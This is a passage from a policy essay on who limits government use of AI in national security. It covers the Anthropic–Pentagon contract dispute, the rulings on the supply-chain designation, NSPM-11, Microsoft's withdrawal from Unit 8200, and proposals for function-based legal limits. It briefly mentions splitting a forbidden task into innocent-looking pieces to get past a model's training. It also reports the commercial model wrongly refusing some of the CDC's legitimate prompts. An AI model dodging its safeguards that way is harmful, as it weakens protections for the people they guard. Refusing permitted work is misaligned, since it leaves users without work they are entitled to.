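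An inspector who cannot follow the model's internal calculations can still change one fact at a time and see how the rank changes. If the neighbour falls from 12th place to 40,000th once the model has both addresses, the inspector has found the mistake. This test requires the same version of the model, the original data and permission to experiment. If the firm has replaced the model and kept no copy, even a fully cleared inspector with a capable technical staff cannot repeat the ranking.

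The board is empty because the president removed its members. Greater access to contractors or a better understanding of AI models will not give it a quorum.

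## Whether the supplier may limit the government's use

A supplier can refuse a use before it happens, when an inspector general or a court has nothing yet to examine. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over this power. Anthropic kept two limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and the Pentagon responded by trying to shut the company out of all defence work.

### Three kinds of limit

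A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train it into the model, or keep the power to withdraw or alter the service.

A contract term works as a check when the agency's lawyers read it and tell officers what they may not do, and when the firm can end the contract after a breach. But a firm that never sees how the agency uses the model will seldom learn of a breach. A term can also obstruct a lawful order, for instance if an officer has to ask the firm for an exception during an unforeseen emergency.

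Training can limit how a model is used even if nobody has read the contract. A model trained to refuse requests for dossiers on political opponents will probably refuse an analyst who asks for one. But training is imprecise. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A determined user can also get around the training by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

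The supplier's power to withdraw or alter the service is the strongest and most dangerous check on the government's use. A firm that hosts a model on its own computers can close the account of an agency that breaks the terms. It could also cut off the model during a hostage rescue, and so could anyone who hacked or threatened the firm.

Anthropic had much less power over the government's use of Claude than the Pentagon first claimed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts to Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Nor can the company change or shut down a model that the department has deployed. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Because Anthropic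 trains Claude Gov, the model may still decline some requests, but the limits in dispute existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's published terms that year let selected agencies use it to analyse foreign intelligence but still banned malicious cyber operations. Anthropic had loosened its limits considerably by January 2026, when its terms for the Pentagon's partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service.

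That autumn the Pentagon asked for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits from the supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

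Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without a human.

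Suspicion grew after press reports that Claude had been used in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports that Anthropic had asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude made officials fear the company would try to restrict it. In court, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

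On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel firms to supply it. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

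Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media a little over an hour later. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two procurement laws, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

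### What the ban covered

Trump's order applied to the whole government, including the CIA, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth's post barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute permitted this. The formal determinations covered defence procurement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

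The determinations therefore reached the NSA and the eight other intelligence bodies inside the department, but not the CIA. Trump's order reached some of the intelligence bodies outside it. The State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security departments, each of which contains an intelligence office, began cutting off Claude within days. But by April the press was reporting that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos.

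The ban's scope was unclear to contractors. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude on other work, or even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Many companies were already nervous by then. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner switched to a rival model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

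### The ruling in California

Anthropic challenged each determination in a different court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in California, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed the law after hearing concerns about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She noted that many software vendors could try to hide something in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

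The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the social media posts, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim during the lawsuit and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it himself. Hegseth also had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent them six identical letters that did not discuss any, so Congress lacked the reasoning it needed to judge the decision.

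On the First Amendment claim, Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the ban and whether the government would have acted anyway. In a post, Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and in a memo, Michael had complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The private talks had stayed polite, and nobody had mentioned a security risk until the dispute became public. Lin concluded that the ban was unlawful retaliation, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond.

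### The ruling in Washington

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the determination under section 4713 and in April declined to suspend it while considering the case. That order and the California injunction concerned different designations, and the injunction stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service described the order as undoing it.

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one. As the National Law Review explains, section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the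 company's motive did not matter.

The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after deployment. The court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited earlier refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

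The majority found no retaliation. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety for years and had kept negotiating after the company published more, so the judges concluded that Anthropic's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" had caused the exclusion. They also accepted that the department needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, and that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to checking Claude's uses system by system.

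Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts, because a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it, here sabotage and malicious interference. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

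Henderson's warning is persuasive because every frontier developer trains its model to decline some requests. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On the majority's reading, the law makes every frontier developer a potential supply chain risk and lets the department decide which to exclude. The two disputed limits were also contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce through the model, so the dispute was not about the training that satisfied the statute.

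The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "risk", since the statutes use different words, but they are harder to reconcile on motive. Both courts noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence against retaliation, while Lin thought it showed that the government was willing to make a quiet deal after a public punishment. Lin was also judging the February posts, which contain the strongest evidence of anger at Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court was reviewing the formal exclusion.

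### After September

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to grant the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint from the technology industry's trade association that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*).

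The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. For now the section 4713 exclusion stands, including for the NSA. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered contract. It is unclear whether that includes, say, a payroll program that runs on Claude, and the National Law Review expects some firms to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

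### The memorandum's rule against outside control

In June, while both lawsuits were pending, NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to the whole national security enterprise. The memorandum requires that no commercial entity be able to block, degrade or materially modify a system without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy, unless the agencies grant an exemption.

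This clearly rules out a remote off switch. It also requires approval for major updates, which the Pentagon already controlled in Claude's case. The approval requirement could help with oversight, because an agency that has to approve each version is more likely to find out why the names on its list changed overnight.

The clause is less clear about the other kinds of limit. A contract term gives the firm a legal claim but does not physically block anything, so a narrow reading of the clause would not cover it. An official who wanted a broader reading could argue that the threat to end the contract amounts to a power to block. If the agency tests and accepts a model that was trained to refuse some requests, it has arguably approved those refusals. Refusals that appear only in use are harder to classify, since the firm may not have intended them.

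The word "repeatedly" also excludes a firm that refuses once and leaves, so the threat of termination applies mainly to suppliers that want to keep the customer and keep arguing.

### What other suppliers allow

OpenAI accepted a clause permitting "all lawful purposes" but published three limits alongside it: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. The weapons limit is weaker than that summary suggests, because it applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance limit by adding wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The law does not clearly forbid such purchases, so the contract is stricter than the law on this point.

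Under NSPM-11, OpenAI might need government approval for an update that made its classifiers reject requests they had previously allowed. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he headed a rival that had just lost the Pentagon's business, but it is fair to ask how much a safety system can do if the customer must approve any change that makes it stricter.

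Since November 2024 Meta has allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, despite its general ban on military use and espionage. An agency can download Llama and run it on its own computers, so Meta cannot see or stop what the agency does with it. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge from its published AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hegseth therefore had some grounds for telling Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

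### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest case of a supplier withdrawing a service from an intelligence agency involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet *Local Call* reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza.

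Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, the company said a review had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Microsoft knew that Unit 8200 was a customer, since chief executive Satya Nadella had met the unit's commander in 2021, but it denied knowing what kind of data the unit planned to store.

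Microsoft opened a new review after the August reports. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised to keep them private. They relied instead on Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith credited the *Guardian* with information that Microsoft could not have obtained.

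Microsoft could therefore verify that the unit was using a lot of storage and some AI tools, but it could not verify what was in the recordings or whether an officer had used one to choose a target. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. The withdrawal showed that a large supplier can enforce its terms against a security agency. But Microsoft withdrew only after sources inside the agency had spoken to journalists, and the withdrawal did nothing for the people in the recordings.

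The table compares how far the suppliers could see and stop what their customers did.

| Supplier and customer | Relevant limit | What the supplier can see | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Not the prompts | Not once deployed |
| OpenAI, Pentagon | Lawful purposes, with added limits | What its classifiers screen | Partly, subject to NSPM-11 |
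| Meta, US agencies | Licence terms | Nothing on the agency's computers | No |
| Microsoft, Israeli defence ministry | No mass surveillance of civilians | Account records, not content | Yes |

If the customer had been an American agency, NSPM-11 would have forbidden a system that Microsoft could switch off without approval. Under the memorandum, suppliers to American agencies therefore lose the one power that worked in the Israeli case.

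### Who should decide

The democratic case for the government is that voters can remove a president and, through Congress, change the law, but cannot remove Amodei. Because there are few frontier developers, a restriction that one or two adopt can work much like a law. The public may like the restrictions in this dispute, but another company could refuse to help enforce sanctions on a country where it has investors, or refuse to serve a president whose party it dislikes. Verkuil's argument against outsourcing public decisions also applies to control by suppliers.

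A supplier's limits could also delay urgent military decisions. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. The military should not have to wait for a company's permission when a missile is on its way. The court record contains no sign that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if a policy allows exceptions, someone has to grant them. At the D.C. Circuit hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying critical technology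 while reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's defenders answer that companies are ordinarily free to decline a sale. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and at least three other suppliers held contracts of the same size. A developer also knows things about its product that the customer does not. Amodei presented the limits partly as a technical warning about how Claude fails, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an aircraft for flight in ice. If the Pentagon can punish a firm for such a warning, other firms will have a reason to keep quiet about their models' faults.

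The supplier's limits may also replace some of the resistance from civil servants that Michaels values. When a model takes over the work of a hundred analysts, resistance can come only from the few people who run it and from limits the supplier has written into the contract or trained into the model. Such limits are a poor substitute, since a firm answers to its investors and may drop its restrictions when a large enough customer objects.

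The government has a strong argument against a supplier that can interfere with an operation already under way, but a much weaker one against a limit that both sides know about when they sign, because it can reject such a limit and buy elsewhere, as it did. Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that went well beyond ending the business.

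However, supplier limits protect only the people the supplier thought of. Anthropic's surveillance term would probably cover the neighbour if he lived in Ohio and an agency ranked the state's whole population. If he lived abroad, the terms would allow the same search because it would count as foreign intelligence analysis.

### Who decides what is lawful

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier's own limits can seem unnecessary because the law already forbids the worst uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell took this view in February, when he said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If the law already forbade everything covered by Anthropic's surveillance limit, accepting that limit would not have restricted the department any further.

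American law has no general offence of "mass surveillance". It has separate rules for wiretaps, phone records, home searches and other methods, with gaps between them. For example, it is unsettled whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data. A department that believes it doesn't could use such data to rank millions of Americans and sincerely maintain that it does no illegal surveillance. Anthropic's term would have been most useful in that situation.

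The government's lawyers often decide in secret what the law allows. From 2006 the surveillance court accepted the executive's argument that the phone records of nearly all Americans were "relevant" to terrorism investigations and that the NSA could therefore collect them in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a supplier asked to analyse those records in 2010 would have had no ground for refusing and no way of knowing that the government had misread the statute.

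A judge had approved that programme, but earlier, after the attacks of September 2001, the NSA had asked phone companies for customers' call records without a court order. Qwest refused because its chief executive believed the requests violated federal privacy law, according to a statement by his lawyer in 2006. Other companies cooperated with the administration's warrantless surveillance, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits over it. Qwest relied on its own view of the law, but an "any lawful use" clause would have made refusing harder, because the government could have called it a breach of contract.

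The executive can also change some of the rules that make a use lawful. The defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the president can replace an executive order. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes should not loosen the contract's limits. This is a sensible precaution against new rules, but it does not help if government lawyers secretly reinterpret the old ones, because OpenAI would not know what interpretation the government was using.

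## The argument that authority should follow function

Under an "any lawful use" clause, only the law limits what an agency does with a model, and much of that law depends on which agency is acting. One proposed remedy is to make authority follow function, so that the same rules apply to a task whichever body performs it. This proposal combines a claim about limits with a claim about permission, and only the claim about limits is easy to defend.

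### Two claims in one phrase

The limits claim is that anyone who performs a task must observe the limits on it. If the law makes a soldier check a person's records before putting him under surveillance, a CIA officer or a contractor who performs the same task must check them too. The permission claim is that anyone who performs a task acquires the legal power to perform it.

The limits claim does not imply the permission claim. An unlicensed driver must still stop at red lights, but stopping does not give him a licence.

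The laws of war provide a more serious example. They limit what a contractor may do in combat but don't give him a soldier's permission to fight. In a war between states, a soldier who kills an enemy soldier within those laws commits no crime, and the other side may not prosecute him for the killing if it captures him. A contractor who takes up arms in the same fight is normally a civilian. The enemy may lawfully shoot at him while he takes part, and may try him for murder if it captures him. He can also commit a war crime, because the ban on torturing prisoners, for example, binds civilians as well as soldiers.

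Similarly, under American law, a covert operation still needs a presidential finding if a CIA contractor does a soldier's job in it, because the military exception Watford describes covers only military personnel.

Permission can also pass from one agency to another without the limits that normally come with it. In *Pooling Powers* (2015), Daphna Renan, a former Justice Department lawyer, describes a case involving Section 702. Under that law, only the NSA could start collecting a foreigner's communications, and it did not need a judge to find probable cause. The FBI then received part of the raw data and searched it in criminal investigations, sometimes for particular Americans. The bureau benefited from a foreign intelligence power without the warrant it would have needed to wiretap those Americans itself. Anyone who accepts the slogan without separating the two claims could end up defending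 this arrangement by arguing that the FBI was now doing the NSA's kind of work.

### Four premises

The case for the limits claim has four premises:

1. The reasons for limiting a power lie in its effects on people's lives, liberty and privacy, not in who uses it.
2. A general-purpose model moves easily between bodies, so limits on one body encourage the government to move the work to another.
3. Legislators can define the relevant functions well enough for officials and courts to apply the definitions.
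4. Some overseer can have jurisdiction over every body involved.

The conclusion is that the law should limit the function, whoever performs it. Each premise has some support in published work, but the wording and combination are reconstructed here, and no single author is known to defend all four. The argument is practical rather than strictly deductive, so someone could agree that limits by function would be desirable and still reject them on the grounds that nobody can define or police the functions.

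### The effect on the person

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) provides the clearest support for the first premise. O'Keefe wants special controls on government AI uses that threaten "life, liberty, and property", chosen by their potential for abuse rather than by agency. His example is a system that combines purchased data, intelligence, camera footage and records such as mortgage applications, then looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it against opponents and ignore its allies. The danger would be much the same whether the Justice Department or Homeland Security ran the system.

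Arithmetic also supports the premise. Suppose a model searches a million people for 100 suspects. It finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The list then contains about 1,000 innocent people and 90 suspects, so more than nine in ten of the names are wrong. The numbers are invented, but the result would be the same whether the Army, the CIA or a private firm ran the model.

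Critics can reply that institutions differ in training and accountability. Soldiers study the law of armed conflict and can face a court martial. Intelligence analysts work to written standards, while an employee of a data firm may have had no comparable training and can resign. The same list may well be safer with some of these people than with others. But this is mainly a reason to put extra limits on the weaker institutions, because a false accusation still does harm when it comes from well-trained people.

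AI also makes institutions more alike. If four institutions rank people with the same model, less of the judgment comes from the staff each one trained. Like Michaels, O'Keefe values officials who can resist abuse, and he fears that developers could build models that always obey.

The critics are right, however, that the effect of a high rank on a person depends partly on what other powers the holder of the list has. A body that can make arrests could detain the neighbour, while one that only writes reports might only add a paragraph to a file. The premise is therefore too strong, although the reasons for a limit still lie mainly in the effects on people.

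### Moving the work to another agency

Renan uses "pooling" to describe the executive combining the powers or expertise of several agencies in ways Congress did not design. In 2010, for example, the government wanted to protect privately owned power grids and similar systems from hackers. The NSA had the expertise, but law and public distrust limited what it could do at home. The Department of Homeland Security faced fewer obstacles but lacked the expertise. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security signed an agreement that created a joint office inside the NSA and required the NSA to support Homeland Security's work. Congress later ratified the arrangement. Renan accepts that pooling can solve real problems, but she warns that legal checks on one agency lose force when it works with agencies that those checks do not bind.

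Frontier models, which did not exist when she wrote, make pooling easier. The 2010 agreement needed a new office and monthly meetings between deputy secretaries, while an agency can share a model by creating accounts for another agency's staff. In NSPM-11 the White House told agencies to share customised AI across the national security enterprise where possible, and gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders until 3 October 2026 to start exchanging data and models. The stated aim is to serve common missions, and nothing in the text suggests a wish to escape limits. But once the CIA can use the Army's model, a rule that restricts only the Army constrains the government much less.

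There is weaker evidence that limits tied to an institution cause governments to move functions elsewhere. Drone strikes moved between the CIA and the military, which shows that a president can move a function, but not that avoiding oversight was the reason. A model is also easier to move than the data it needs. The CIA might have an identical copy of a Homeland Security model and still be unable to rank travellers, because it lacks the border records. The memorandum's plan to share data as well as models could therefore matter more than sharing models alone.

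### Keeping powers apart

If limits on one agency encourage the government to use another, one response is to apply the same limits to both. Another is to strengthen the barriers between them, because some rules protect people by treating institutions differently.

The best-known American example is the 1947 statute that created the CIA. It gave the agency no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no "internal security functions", as the Rockefeller Commission quoted in its 1975 report on the CIA's activities inside the United States. The U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* still contains nearly the same words. A CIA officer who thinks a neighbour is dangerous therefore cannot arrest him or order his bank to hand over records. The officer has to persuade the FBI to act, and its agents work under different rules and may disagree.

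Many European countries also separate intelligence from policing. According to *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), people commonly regard this separation as a safeguard against concentrating power in one service. It also reduces the risk that officials will arbitrarily use information they obtained in secret.

Britain has considered writing a similar separation into its surveillance law. In 2015 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee proposed a separate law for the intelligence agencies' intrusive powers. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, disagreed in *Principles*, a chapter of his report *A Question of Trust*. Police and MI5 surveillance teams use the same techniques, often have the same targets and can to some extent stand in for each other. Anderson thought a separate law would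 be "a retrograde step", and recommended that equivalent powers carry equivalent conditions. He did not suggest extending every power to every body, and he left bulk data collection and hacking with the intelligence agencies, the only bodies that used them.

Anderson's position shows that agencies can share limits and still have separate powers. The police and MI5 can follow the same rules for tapping a phone even though only the police make arrests. The value of keeping powers separate is a good reason to reject the permission claim, under which an agency could acquire police powers by doing police work, but not a reason to reject the limits claim.

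Separation fails, though, if one agency can freely pass the results of its work to another. The CIA cannot detain the neighbour, but it could send his name to a body that can. Renan recalls that after the attacks of September 2001, the FBI and the immigration service combined their powers and detained nearly 1,000 people, most of them from the Middle East. She still does not want to restore the old barriers between agencies. She thinks that dividing powers between agencies gives officials a reason to work together, because two agencies with different powers can do more jointly than either can alone, and that stricter separation may only make their cooperation less visible.

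German law offers a way to regulate the transfer of information from intelligence services to the police. In a 2022 case about Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that such a service may begin surveillance on weaker grounds than the police need, because it has no coercive powers to act on what it learns. But the service may generally give the police information from intrusive surveillance only if the police could have used similarly intrusive means to collect it for the new purpose. Under such a rule, the CIA could not send the FBI a ranking that the FBI was not allowed to produce itself.

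### Defining the function

Anderson's report contains some of the best evidence that one set of definitions can serve many institutions. According to its chapter *Intelligence*, Britain's three main intelligence agencies were among about 600 bodies entitled to use the powers under review. But those powers included obtaining phone records, which is a fairly easy act to identify, whereas work done with a general-purpose model is harder to divide into separate acts.

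The term "collection" illustrates the problem. American intelligence rules attach duties to collecting information about people, but a firm may already have trained a model on a vast amount of personal data before an agency buys it. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that, without guidance, one could argue that the agency had collected all that data and so owed storage and sharing duties that were not designed for AI models. Interim guidance in 2024 addressed the uncertainty. Treating the purchase as collection could give the agency duties towards data it cannot find or delete. But if nothing about the model ever counts as collection, an analyst could ask it for facts it has memorised about a person and claim to have collected nothing.

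Officials can also choose the label that suits them. Watford warns about this with hacking tools, and a model that searches, ranks and recommends is at least as easy to label in different ways.

A definition is harder to manipulate if it describes what happens to people rather than the technology or the agency's purpose. A legislator might regulate "using automated analysis to score or rank identifiable people so that officials can decide whom to watch, search, detain or attack". This definition covers the running example in all four arrangements without using the words "intelligence" or "collection". It excludes payroll software and most translation.

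The definition is still unclear in some cases. A tool that scores addresses, as ELITE does, falls outside it unless scoring a man's address counts as scoring him. An analyst who asks for a summary of one file has ranked nobody, but if she requests 500 summaries and sorts them herself, the outcome is nearly the same as if the tool had ranked the people. Replacing "score or rank" with "assess" would cover her, but also many routine background checks. O'Keefe recognises that a narrow definition leaves room for abuse, while a broad one hampers useful government work. He proposes exempting narrow AI systems in advance, and suggests that controls could cover criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.

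O'Keefe compares his proposal to the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids the use of regular military forces for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The Act restricts this function only when a particular institution, the military, performs it, so it does not restrict the FBI. O'Keefe would apply the same default ban to any executive agency that used AI for a listed function.

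The premise holds for central cases such as the ranked list, which is as much as most laws achieve. Courts have argued for generations about what counts as a "search", and the word remains useful. But the definition will not work if the agency alone decides whether it applies, so someone outside the agency has to be able to check decisions such as Homeland Security's determination that ELITE was not high-impact.

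### An overseer for every body

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposes one authority to review AI in all national security systems. It bases this authority on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose counterterrorism remit covers both military and civilian programmes, except covert operations. In an article for Just Security, Deeks suggested a joint congressional committee on AI with a national security subcommittee. Either body could continue to oversee an AI model that moved from one agency to another.

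A single overseer might not understand what it was overseeing. Staff of European oversight bodies told FRA in interviews that legal skills dominate their work. The American privacy board had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and identified only one as a technologist. An overseer responsible for every agency would need people who understand battlefield targeting, intercepted communications and immigration databases, and few people know all three.

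An oversight body might also grow too close to the agencies it oversees. FRA's interviewees, mostly from oversight bodies, called their relations with the services "cooperative and not adversarial". Services sometimes asked overseers to witness the destruction of data, for example. This could reflect healthy trust or capture, and the interviews cannot show which, because the overseers were largely describing themselves and FRA could not interview the services. In Britain, the intelligence services themselves worried that a single commission would "mark its own homework" if it both authorised and inspected surveillance, according to Law Gazette's *Should judges rather than ministers sign interception warrants?*. Anderson replied that experience did not support this concern.

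Capture is probably a greater danger for a small office that deals with only one agency. Just Security's article makes this complaint about civil liberties offices inside agencies, which agency leaders can sideline. An overseer that covers several agencies can also compare them, and might notice, for example, that the Army had rejected a model for its error rate while the CIA was still using it.

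The better objection is that a single overseer is a single point of failure. If the privacy board had been the only outside check on AI at every agency, the dismissals that left it without a quorum would have weakened oversight of them all. The premise is more plausible in a weaker form, in which several overseers share the work and at least one can trace a ranking from the data seller to the officer who acts on it.

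### Relying on commanders and agency heads

The White House holds instead that authority should follow the chain of command. NSPM-11 describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. According to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that chain runs from the American people through the president they elected. On this view, there is little need for extra limits based on function or for another overseer, because every officer already answers to someone and the president answers to voters.

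This position has the advantage of identifying a person who is responsible and can immediately stop the use of a model. It also avoids extra rules, which take time that a commander in combat may not have.

But a commander can properly answer for a system only if he understands how it performs. According to the Miller Center excerpt, the intelligence director's office did not understand the NSA tools it misdescribed to the surveillance court. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. Commanders will therefore have less of the information they need to do what the White House expects of them. Voters have even less information, and they cannot punish a president for a secret list they do not know exists.

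The chain also leaves out private firms. NSPM-11 defines it as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control, so a company that sells a finished ranking is not part of it. Contracts may extend the memorandum's principles to some firms, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the government will turn those principles into contract requirements. But a data seller further up the supply chain may never sign such a contract.

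The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* uses "government-wide oversight mechanisms" to hold agency heads accountable for the cybersecurity of national security systems in the defence department, the intelligence community and civilian agencies. If agency heads need outside supervision to keep hackers out of a system, they probably also need it when they use a system to rank people. This comparison supports common rules more than independent oversight, because the president can direct the officials who supervise the agencies.

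### Common limits with stricter rules above them

A middle position sets minimum limits for each function and allows stricter rules for particular institutions. A body that wanted to rank people would need its own legal power to do so, and would have to obey the common limits on ranking and any stricter rules specific to it. Anderson's recommendations come close to this, as they combine equal conditions for shared powers with some powers that only the intelligence agencies use.

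For a ranked list, the common limits might be these:

- A named official approves the purpose and the maximum length of the list before anyone runs the model.
- The operator tests the model on cases with known answers and records how often it is wrong.
- An official examines the underlying records before anyone acts against a person on the list.
- Whoever runs the model keeps the data, the version and the results, so that an overseer can repeat the ranking.
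- An agency may pass a name to another body only if that body could lawfully have produced the ranking itself.

The stricter rules would apply in addition to these. The CIA would still have no police powers, and contractors could not approve names. The Army could face tighter limits at home than abroad.

Common limits meant as a minimum can come to be treated as sufficient. An agency lawyer may take compliance with them as proof that nothing more is necessary, and a legislator who has passed one general law may lose interest in the harder laws specific to each institution. The common limits also have to be loose enough for every institution they cover. A unit under fire cannot read a hundred files, so the law would need an exception for emergencies, and agencies would have a reason to define emergencies broadly.

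The combined approach still has an advantage over either part alone, because moving the work from the Army to the CIA would no longer remove every limit, and common limits would not give the CIA the Army's powers.

### The neighbour under common limits

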